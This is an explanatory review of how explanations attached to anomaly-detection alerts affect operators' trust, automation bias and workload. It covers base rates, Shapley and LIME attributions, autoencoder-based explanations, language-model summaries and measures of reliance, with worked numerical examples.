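# How explanations of flagged anomalies affect operators' trust, automation bias and workload

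## What operators do with alerts, and what explanations are meant to change

Anomaly detection is the automated search for cases that do not fit the usual pattern, such as a card payment unlike the customer's others, a crack in a casting, a burst of traffic to an odd network port, or a bearing that runs too hot. The software, called the detector, scores each case by how unusual it is. Someone sets a threshold, and each case that scores above it becomes an alert. The alert often goes first to an operator, who may be a quality inspector, a fraud analyst, a security analyst or a controller in a control room. The operator has roughly three options: accept the alert and act on it, dismiss it, or escalate it to someone with more time or authority.

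Many detectors now also show the operator an explanation to help them decide how to respond. An explanation here is any information about why the detector produced the alert, from a box drawn on an image to a written sentence. The amount and kind of help an operator needs depend first on how many of the alerts are real.

### Why most alerts are false

A plant's sensors might produce 10,000 readings a day, of which 20 come from real faults. A good detector might catch 95% of the faults and wrongly flag only 1% of the normal readings.

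| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Normal readings | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 119 | about 9,881 | 10,000 |

The operator gets about 119 alerts, of which about 19 (16%) are real. An operator who accepted every alert would send a maintenance crew out about 100 times unnecessarily, while one who dismissed every alert would be right about five times in six but would miss every fault the detector had found. Neither policy needs a person to carry it out, so an operator is useful only if they can tell the real alerts from the false ones, and for that they need more information than the alert itself.

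The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly anomalous, which is 0.2% in this plant. If b is the base rate, h the share of real anomalies that the detector catches and f the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are real (the positive predictive value) is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Because b is so small, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on f. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% lifts that share from 16% to about 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 66%. Most people don't expect this, because a detector that is right about 99% of normal readings sounds like one they should obey. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

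In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the same calculation to computer security. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that if a smaller share were real, the security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. This was a guess about behaviour, but other researchers had already seen the pattern elsewhere. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason why people neglect it. They traced many of those alarms to designers who chose the trade-off between false alarms and misses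 without considering the base rate.

### Ignoring, accepting and checking

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments, with 256 participants, on how people respond to alarms that are more or less likely to be true. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system judged containers of the finished product. They either ordered rework or let each container pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to keep up the plant's supplies. The alarm system was equally good at telling good containers from bad in every group. The experimenters changed only the base rate of bad containers, so that the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another.

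In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 participants ended up ignoring more than nine alarms in ten. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Alert fatigue is a related, looser term for people becoming less responsive as they handle a long stream of alerts, most of them false. Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring the alarms was rational for anyone trying to make as many correct decisions as possible. If nine alarms in ten are false and nothing distinguishes the tenth, dismissing them all produces the most correct decisions. This is a poor policy only where missing a true alarm does much more harm than responding to a false one, as is usually the case in a real plant.

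In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm by opening a heat image of the container. The image was always accurate, but checking it took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the supplies. Participants now almost never ignored alarms. Even in the group where 90% of alarms were false, they checked most of them and got 98% of their decisions on alarms right. In the groups where 70% and 90% of alarms were true, participants got only 82% and 87% right, respectively, because they accepted many alarms without checking.

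Checking the alarms reduced the number of supply orders participants completed. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, they completed about 61 on average, against 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, but participants kept checking much as before. The fourth added another task, and this extra workload changed how participants dealt with the alarms.

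The participants were students in short sessions, and the check they used was quick and never wrong. A fraud analyst may search through months of account history and still not know whether an alert was correct, so the students' tendency to verify everything probably overstates how much operators check at work. Workload, the mental effort a task demands of the operator, soon limits how many alerts an operator can check. If each of the plant's 119 alerts takes three minutes to check, the operator spends about six hours checking, about five of them on normal readings.

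### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The vocabulary comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it developed around cockpits and control rooms. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed competing definitions and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. For example, a controller's belief that the detector is usually right about pumps is trust, while shutting down a pump because the detector flagged it is reliance.

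Trust influences whether operators rely on a detector but doesn't determine it, because workload also matters. An operator who trusts the detector may have no time to use it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes people who reported high trust but chose to work manually, and others who reported low trust but relied on poor automation when they were busy. Higher scores on a trust questionnaire therefore don't show that an explanation changed operators' decisions.

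Alarm researchers often distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. In the broader sense, reliance means that the operator's final decision follows the detector, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

Over-reliance is following the detector when it is wrong, as when an operator shuts down a healthy pump. Under-reliance is overruling the detector when it is right, as when an operator dismisses a true alert and the pump seizes. Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. The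 goal is calibration, which means trust that matches what the automation can do, so more trust is not in itself a good result for an explanation.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots flying simulated scenarios in computerised cockpits. They defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on the cue instead of checking the evidence themselves. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong alert, for instance by closing a valve when the pressure gauge beside it reads normal. In an omission error, the operator misses a real anomaly because the detector did not flag it, for instance when no alert comes up and nobody checks a gauge that is in the red.

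Skitka counted both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target and watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events, and on six other occasions its recommendation contradicted the instruments. Everyone with the aid knew that it could err and that the instruments were always accurate.

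Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid still helped overall, with about 89% of responses correct, compared with 84% without it. Both groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort.

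The students in the report estimated the aid's reliability at between 81% and 82%, when it was actually 94%, yet they still followed its mistakes. Overestimating the machine therefore cannot fully explain automation bias.

Attention is a more plausible explanation for at least part of it. Complacency here means monitoring the automation less than one should. For example, a controller with four screens to watch might stop looking at the one the detector covers. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had long treated as separate problems, and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple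 practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

Even so, operators can make the same wrong decision for different reasons. One operator never opens the raw data. Another opens it, sees that it contradicts the alert, and decides the detector must be right. A third looks at the contradicting gauge without taking it in. An explanation might help the first operator and do nothing for the third. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a single cause and a single remedy for omission errors that come about in different ways. It is safest to use the word only to describe what the operator did, and to leave the reason open until there is evidence for it.

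### Two hopes and a worry

People who add explanations to alerts generally hope that operators will catch more of the wrong alerts, since a bad reason is easier to spot than a bad score. For example, if the detector flagged a payment because it came from abroad, an analyst who can see that the customer is on holiday can dismiss the alert. They also hope that explanations will save operators effort by showing them where to look.

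Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced railway signallers working with a system that sets train routes automatically. The system gives no sign of which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate it from experience. Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends mostly on how reliable and competent the automation is, but among these signallers, understanding what the system was doing was the strongest dimension of trust. Slides from NASA suggest that transparency, meaning a display of what the automation is doing and why, could improve people's poor responses to automation failures without losing the benefits of automation. The slides call this "a free lunch", with a question mark.

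*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice that was right 75% of the time. When the display also showed which factors the advice took into account and how they affected each option, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, and reported lower workload and higher trust.

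The concern is that any explanation makes people more likely to agree with the advice. The same paper cites three earlier experiments in which this happened. In two, by Tatasciore and colleagues and by Tatasciore and Loft, greater transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong overall, but it also biased them towards agreeing, and most of the improvement came from accepting right advice. In the third, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with the more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right from wrong advice.

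The hopes of catching more wrong alerts and reducing workload can also conflict, because operators have to check alerts to catch the wrong ones. An explanation can shorten the check, for example by naming the one sensor out of forty that the operator needs to look at. It can also replace the check, if the operator reads "bearing temperature high", finds it plausible and clicks accept. Both save time, so researchers can't distinguish them by timing operators, but they can by looking at what operators decide when alerts are wrong.

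An explanation that improves results when most advice is correct will not necessarily do so when most alerts are false. Suppose an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. With 100 pieces of advice that are right 75% of the time, they accept 7.5 more correct ones and 2.5 more wrong ones, so their accuracy rises. With the same explanation, the operator with 119 alerts would respond to about two more real faults and make about ten more unnecessary callouts.

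## The types of explanation and how each is produced

The way software produces an explanation limits which mistakes the explanation can expose, because it can help an operator reject a wrong alert only if it adds something the alert leaves out. A bar chart, a heatmap and a fluent paragraph can add very little, since all three can come from the same few numbers that went into the detector. A list of similar past alerts also includes what people found when they investigated those alerts.

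### Sharing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input (amount, temperature, port number) a share of the anomaly score. The most popular method uses the Shapley value from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the extra profit they bring, averaged over all the groups of colleagues they might join. In a detector, the inputs replace the employees and the anomaly score replaces the profit.

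If v(S) is the score when the detector has only the inputs in the set S, and there are d inputs in all, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factorials only count orderings. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent recipe: add the inputs one at a time in random order, note how much the score rises when input i arrives, and average that rise over all orders.

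Suppose a detector measures a pump's temperature and pressure and flags any reading that scores above 0.50. One reading scores 0.90. The score would be 0.10 with neither input, 0.40 with only the temperature and 0.20 with only the pressure. If the inputs are added one at a time, either can come first.

| Order | Temperature adds | Pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
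| Pressure first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The operator sees a bar of 0.50 for temperature and one of 0.30 for pressure. Together they make 0.80, which equals the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Shapley values always add up to the total change, which is much of their appeal.

The bars also don't show how much of the score comes from the two readings in combination. On its own, the temperature adds 0.30 and the pressure 0.10. The remaining 0.40 appears only when the detector has both, perhaps because pumps often run hot or at high pressure but rarely do both at once. The formula splits this joint effect evenly between the bars, so the operator can't tell that neither reading would have raised an alert by itself. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) describes a similar problem with the usual attribution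 methods in water systems, where sensors, pumps and valves constantly affect one another, and proposes a method that accounts for those interactions.

The exact calculation becomes impossible with many inputs, because d inputs form 2ᵈ sets. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used a fraud dataset with 54 inputs, which form about 18 quadrillion sets. Software normally estimates the shares from a sample of sets, but the researchers trained a separate neural network to predict them directly, so that they would be ready within milliseconds. The reviewers in the study saw the score, its percentile, a bar chart of the four largest shares, and short phrases that the software generated from the shares, such as "Age value of 70 is high".

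### What counts as an absent input

The formula needs scores for cases in which some inputs are missing, but most detectors can't run without every input. The software has to substitute values for the missing ones, and the choice of values changes the bars.

The simplest filler is a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be with a model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero, being male gets a share of either 0 or −10 for the same person and the same prediction, depending only on which gender is coded as 0.

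A marginal approach replaces the missing inputs with values from randomly chosen past cases and averages the resulting scores. Because it ignores the inputs that are present, the detector may have to score a combination that never occurs, such as the temperature of a pump at full load with the pressure of a pump at a standstill. A conditional approach keeps the combinations realistic by drawing only on past cases that resemble the inputs that are present. However, developers rarely know the distribution they should draw from and must approximate it, a problem that *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) addresses. Conditional values can also give credit to an input that the detector doesn't use, if that input is correlated with one that it does. Counterfactual versions take the replacement values from cases with a different outcome, so that the bars compare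 a flagged payment with payments that went through.

The pump's scores above came from a fixed baseline of normal readings. The conditional approach gives different numbers if temperature and pressure usually rise together, because a high temperature then implies a high pressure. The expected score with only the temperature known might be 0.70 instead of 0.40. If it is also 0.70 with only the pressure known, each input raises the score by 0.60 when it is added first and by 0.20 when it is added second, so both bars show the average, 0.40. The chart no longer ranks temperature first, even though the reading, the detector and the score are the same.

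Correlation between sensors can even make the chart point to the wrong sensor. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8, tampered only with the second, and used the Shapley value to test for tampering at the first. The larger the tampering at the second sensor, the more often the test wrongly picked out the first, with a probability approaching one. This happens because the two sensors usually agree, so when one reads far too high, a normal reading from the other becomes surprising, and adding it raises the score. Scoring each sensor separately avoided the mistake. Blum and colleagues also proved that for independent sensors, under their model of the detector, separate scores work exactly as well as Shapley values and take far less computation.

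LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar bar chart in a different way. It makes altered copies of a case, each with some parts removed at random, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The sum uses only a handful of parts, and their weights become the bars. The method works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction for a single image took about ten minutes. The weighted sum describes the model only for cases close to the original, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that even there it can differ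 greatly from the network it stands for. Since the copies are random, two runs on the same alert can also produce different bars. Developers can fix the random seed to keep the bars the same, but *LIMEtree* (2020) calls the result an illusion of stability.

### Detectors that learn only what is normal

Most plants have few recorded faults, so developers often train a detector on normal data alone. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and rebuilds them. It learns to rebuild normal readings well and tends to rebuild unusual ones badly. If sensor i reads xᵢ and the network rebuilds it as x̂ᵢ, the reconstruction error is (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)². The anomaly score is the sum or average of these errors over all sensors.

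Producing an explanation then takes little extra work. Once the total error passes a threshold, the method in *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) lists the signals with the largest individual errors and finds the affected subsystem in a look-up table. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, show each signal's share of the error as a slice of a ring. When the operator selects a slice, a plot opens with one line for the sensor's readings and another for the autoencoder's reconstruction, which approximates what the sensor should have read.

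Such a plot can expose a false alert that a bar chart would not. A bearing takes minutes to heat up, so a temperature that jumps 40 degrees between two readings suggests a loose wire. But the network estimates the "expected" line from the same readings, including any faulty ones, so a single bad value can distort the reconstruction of every related reading. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes a test of a simpler reconstruction method on car data. When a car's weight was replaced with an extreme value, the largest error appeared in engine size rather than weight.

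Several methods are meant to trace a reconstruction error back to the inputs that caused it. One 2019 paper calculates Shapley values for the reconstruction error, which identified the altered input more reliably than the raw errors did. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) adapts the formula to work with any kind of anomaly score. The method in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) selects the inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed worst, then uses Shapley values to find which other inputs influenced each bad reconstruction.

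A method called ARCANA instead searches for the smallest repair. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies it to heating equipment. For readings x, the software looks for corrected readings x′ that make

(1 − α) × ½‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² + α‖x′ − x‖₁

as small as possible, where AE(x′) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x′. The first term is small when the network rebuilds the corrected readings well, and the second is small when the corrections are few and slight. With α set to 0.8, the search strongly favours changing only a few sensors. The operator gets the three sensors that needed the largest corrections. This works only if a fault disturbs a few sensors, which is the assumption behind the method, and a fault that has already spread through a plant breaks it.

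### Highlights on images

A highlight is a feature attribution laid over a picture. A saliency map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them, and marks the patches that contribute most to the result. An autoencoder trained on pictures of good products can reconstruct the picture, and the highlight then colours the pixels where the reconstruction differs from the original.

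The inspector sees a box or a heatmap. If it covers a reflection or a piece of the conveyor belt, the inspector can quickly see that the alert is probably wrong. In a well-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used highlighted image regions to show that a classifier was separating wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the highlight covers a real scratch, it shows where the detector responded, but the inspector still has to judge whether the scratch is deep enough to matter.

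The problem of absent inputs also applies to images, because software has to paint something over a patch to remove it. *LIMEtree* points out that filling the snowy patches of the husky picture with their average colour leaves an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. The classifier's output may then barely change, making the snow seem unimportant even though it was decisive.

### Counterfactuals, past cases and confidence scores

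A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the case not to be flagged. The software usually searches for the smallest change that takes the score below the threshold. For the pump, resetting the temperature to normal lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, and resetting the pressure lowers it to 0.40. Both scores are below the 0.50 threshold, so there are two correct counterfactuals, one with a normal temperature and one with a normal pressure. An operator who sees both learns that the alert depends on the combination, which the bar chart did not show, but an operator who sees only one may check only that sensor.

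Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, built counterfactuals for alerts about attacks on drones. They confined the search to values that occur in the training data, because otherwise the smallest change might produce values that no real network packet could have. The screen shows each change as an old value and a new one, or a message that no valid counterfactual exists. They treat these changes as evidence about the alert, not as advice, because an operator can't alter a packet that has already arrived. They also provide a what-if tool in which the operator changes a value and sees the new prediction, but neither tool can show whether the original value was true.

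Similar past cases can sometimes help with that. Dix and colleagues group anomalies that have similar patterns of errors across all signals. If a matching anomaly two weeks ago turned out to be a clogged coal mill, the operator has a good first guess. The operator also has good reason to doubt the alert if the last five matches all turned out to be a loose cable, and this evidence comes from outside the detector. The method only works if somebody investigated the earlier cases and recorded what they found. A new kind of fault has no match, and two different faults can produce the same pattern.

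Many screens also show a confidence score. This is often the anomaly score or its percentile, neither of which is the probability that the alert is real. In the plant with 10,000 readings and 20 faults a day, 100 readings lie above the 99th percentile, and at most 20 of them can be faults. Developers can estimate the true probability by counting how many past alerts at each score proved real, but this requires many investigated alerts, and the estimate goes out of date when the base rate changes. Even an accurate probability doesn't explain why a particular alert was raised. A detector can also be wrong when its confidence score is high, and Nguyen and colleagues included such cases in their experiment so that participants couldn't rely on the score alone.

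### Written and conversational explanations

The simplest written explanations are templates. A rule takes the variable with the largest share of the anomaly score and produces a phrase such as "temperature is high", which contains no more information than that variable's bar in a chart. A language model can combine several outputs and add background from documents.

*AXIS*, a master's dissertation (Dutta, 2025), describes one such system for a water treatment testbed. An autoencoder raises the alert, and a weighted mix of three attribution methods selects the component with the highest combined score. The software uses that component's name to retrieve its specifications and connections from a collection of 230 documents. A language model infers what an attacker might be trying to achieve, and the software fetches matching entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.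 The model then writes a summary of the anomaly, possible causes, likely consequences and recommended steps.

This text helps an operator who doesn't remember what the sensor AIT-201 measures. It may also expose a wrong alert if the retrieved documents describe a harmless cause, such as a routine cleaning cycle. But the language model never examines the plant. It starts from the component that the attribution ranked first, and it can add its own mistakes. For example, a simpler version of Dutta's system, without the filters on retrieval, gave the wrong catalogue number for an attack technique.

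In a conversational explanation, the operator asks questions instead of reading a fixed text. In the drone system, a language model identifies the type of explanation needed, calls the matching tool, such as the Shapley calculation or the counterfactual search, and puts the output into sentences. Nguyen and colleagues gave a comparison group the same tools on an ordinary dashboard. When the detector was wrong, that group kept more of its correct first judgements than the conversational group did.

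### When the detector or the explanation is wrong

An explanation is most useful when the detector is wrong and the explanation shows the mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right 94% of the time, and most people would have trusted it. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who knows what a message header looks like can see that this is a bad reason, because it conflicts with something they already know, as with the foreign payment by a customer on holiday.

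Operators find it much harder to spot a detector's error when the explanation looks plausible. Suppose a pump reads 95 °C and 6 bar. A bearing may be failing and both readings may be correct, or the bearing may be fine, with a thermometer that has drifted upwards and pressure that is high because demand is high. The detector receives the same readings in both cases, so it gives the same score of 0.90, and the chart shows the same contributions, 0.50 for temperature and 0.30 for pressure. The operator sees temperature listed first, as it would be for a failing bearing, and sends out a crew even if the bearing is fine.

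A better attribution method would not solve this. Any explanation that software calculates only from the detector and its inputs must be the same whenever the inputs are. To tell the two possibilities apart, the operator needs other evidence, such as a second thermometer, the maintenance log or the sound of the pump. Even if the operator finds that a reading is false, there may still be a real problem with the process. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses an attack in which someone holds a water tank's level sensor at a low value and the tank overflows. An operator who noticed the false reading and dismissed the alert as a sensor fault would leave the water running.

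The detector can also be right while the explanation is wrong. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested this on data from two water systems and a simulated chemical plant, where they knew which sensor or actuator each attack had manipulated. They ranked the components by each one's error at the moment of the first alert. The best of the five detectors ranked the manipulated component first in 40 of the 103 attacks it caught (39%). In about a third of those 103 attacks, the manipulated component wasn't among the top ten.

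Timing was a large part of the problem. In one attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor caused the plant to shut down its reverse osmosis stage, which purifies the water. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger an alert, so the detector responded more than 100 seconds later, when many other components had reacted and also looked abnormal. At the moment of detection, saliency maps, Shapley values and a relative of LIME called LEMNA did no better than raw error. They improved when the researchers gave them data that began exactly when the attack did, but in a working plant nobody knows that moment in advance.

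A written explanation can make such an error more convincing. Dutta examined an attack on two sensors, AIT-402 and AIT-502, that aimed to overdose the water with chemicals. The detector caught it, but the attribution ranked a different sensor, AIT-201, first. Given only that sensor, the language model confidently described a minor disturbance in a conductivity measurement and missed the attack. An operator who read this explanation could reasonably have dismissed a true alert. When Dutta supplied the top three sensors instead of one, the model identified the two that mattered and played down the third. A single attack can't show how often a longer list would help, but this one suggests that passing only the top component to a language model is a poor design.

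### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects what the detector responded to. Researchers often check this with a deletion test, in which they replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with ordinary values and see how far the score falls. Nguyen and colleagues measure the fall after replacing the top k inputs,

Δₖ = p(x) − average of p(x with the top k inputs replaced),

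where p is the predicted probability of the original verdict, and then average Δₖ over k from 1 to 5.

The pump has only two inputs, so k stops at 2, and its score can be used as p. If the chart ranks temperature first, replacing temperature lowers the score by 0.70 and replacing both inputs lowers it by 0.80, an average drop of 0.75. If the chart ranked pressure first, the drops would be 0.50 and 0.80, an average of 0.65. Ranking temperature first is therefore more faithful. Like the Shapley formula, the test requires replacement values, so choosing different ones can change the result.

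A good score means only that the explanation matches the detector. The charts for the drifting thermometer and the failing bearing both score 0.75, because the calculation uses no information about the bearing itself. Fung and colleagues instead tested each ranking against the component that someone had actually manipulated, which is possible only where the true cause is on record.

Usefulness depends on the operator as well. An explanation is useful if it helps the operator dismiss more false alerts without dismissing more true ones, or reach the same decision with less work. A plot of the past week's temperatures may do this even though it shows nothing about how the detector works, and a perfectly faithful chart with forty bars may not. Faithfulness is also a poor guide to what people find clear. Of the eight Shapley variants that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared, the one with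 a baseline of zero did best on their deletion test, but reviewers were least likely to call it clear.

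## How trust, automation bias and workload are measured

Researchers can tell whether an explanation is useful only by studying people who work with it. They ask operators how much they trust the detector, count how often operators follow it when it is right and when it is wrong, and estimate their workload. Many of these methods come from experiments on AI advice in general, in which a model might predict whether a hotel review is fake and a person makes the final decision. The methods also apply to alerts, because an alert is in effect advice to treat a case as anomalous.

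### Trust questionnaires

The trust questionnaire researchers use most with AI is one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12.

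Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether a single score can measure both trust and distrust in AI. They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the AI performed well and in the other it failed, for example by stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A statistical model with a single trust factor fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though it still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

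Explanations might make an analyst trust the detector's alerts on online purchases more and its alerts on foreign purchases less. A single average trust score across both could then show no change.

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA), published in 2019, has 19 statements in six groups: reliability and competence, understandability and predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the person's general tendency to trust, and trust in the system. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists all the statements and rates the questionnaire 62% on a checklist of how well it was built. One of its criticisms is that the statements don't capture trust as Körber defined it.

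Two of those statements can make the results of an explanation study misleading. Almost any readable explanation, even a false one, will make people agree more with "I was able to understand why things happened", so a higher total may come from the understandability items alone. An operator who knows that five alerts in six are false may well agree with "A system malfunction is likely", and this accurate answer will lower their trust score. Researchers can't tell from either questionnaire whether trust is calibrated unless they compare the scores with how reliable the detector is.

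### Why rated trust and reliance come apart

Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching operators at work, because reported trust is only weakly linked to reliance. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between rated trust and how often people agreed with an AI system's advice. The square of the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 6%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.425, between people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it, but these measures still share only 18% of their variation.

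Operators' reported trust in a detector can differ from how often they act in line with its alerts. They can agree with an alert without relying on it, as when a fraud analyst blocks a flagged payment they would have blocked anyway. A trust questionnaire also usually covers the detector as a whole, while operators decide about one alert at a time. Convenience affects reliance too. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of the social barriers to asking an expert.

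An explanation can change behaviour without changing trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with fake hotel reviews in which average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. But when participants' first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, those who saw explanations corrected themselves 39% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't.

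Trust can also change while performance doesn't. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 military personnel who searched sonar images for threats on the sea floor over more than 24 hours without sleep. An imperfect aid marked possible targets. As the participants grew tired, they trusted the aid less but detected targets with it about as accurately as before.

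*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021) also describes practical problems with questionnaires. Operators have to stop work to fill them in, so questionnaires can't measure their trust from minute to minute. The questions may make operators think about trust when they otherwise wouldn't, and employees may give the answers they think their employer wants.

### Counting agreements and switches

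The alternative is to count decisions. The simplest count is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the detector / all decisions.

This includes every case in which the operator would have reached the same decision alone. To separate those out, researchers ask the operator for a first judgement, show the detector's verdict, and let the operator revise it. In an alert queue, the operator already knows that every case has been flagged, so researchers have to hide the flags and mix in cases that the detector passed as normal.

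With a first judgement on record, they can count how often the detector changes the operator's mind:

switch fraction = decisions switched to match the detector / decisions where the first judgement differed from the detector.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives both formulas. A high switch fraction is good if the detector was right in the disputed cases and bad if it was wrong, so Schemmer and colleagues split the switches in two. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first judgements that they keep against wrong advice:

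RAIR = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements that met right advice

RSR = right first judgements kept against wrong advice / all right first judgements that met wrong advice.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect operator would score 1 on each. Cases in which the operator's first judgement and the advice agree don't count towards either.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 alerts, of which 14 are real and six are false.

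| | First judgement | Alerts | After seeing the detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right (14) | Right | 8 | Keeps all 8 |
| | Wrong | 6 | Corrects 3 |
| Detector wrong (6) | Right | 4 | Keeps 1, gives up 3 |
| | Wrong | 2 | Both stay wrong |

RAIR is 3/6, or 0.50, and RSR is 1/4, or 0.25. The analyst was right on 8 + 4 = 12 alerts at first and on 8 + 3 + 1 = 12 at the end, so accuracy is 60% both times. Accuracy alone doesn't show the detector's effect on the analyst's decisions. The analyst switched on six of the ten disputed alerts, correcting three errors and making three new ones, and the agreement fraction rose from 50% to 80%. In a bank, the two sets of errors could have very different costs, which is why some fraud studies weight outcomes by the money at stake.

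The new errors are over-reliance, which papers calculate in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers had not settled on common measures. Many papers count all the wrong advice that people follow, which here gives five out of six, or 83%. Counting only the wrong advice on alerts that the analyst had first judged correctly gives three out of four, or 75%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides those three errors by all the disputed cases, which gives 30%. Readers can't compare over-reliance rates between papers without checking the denominators.

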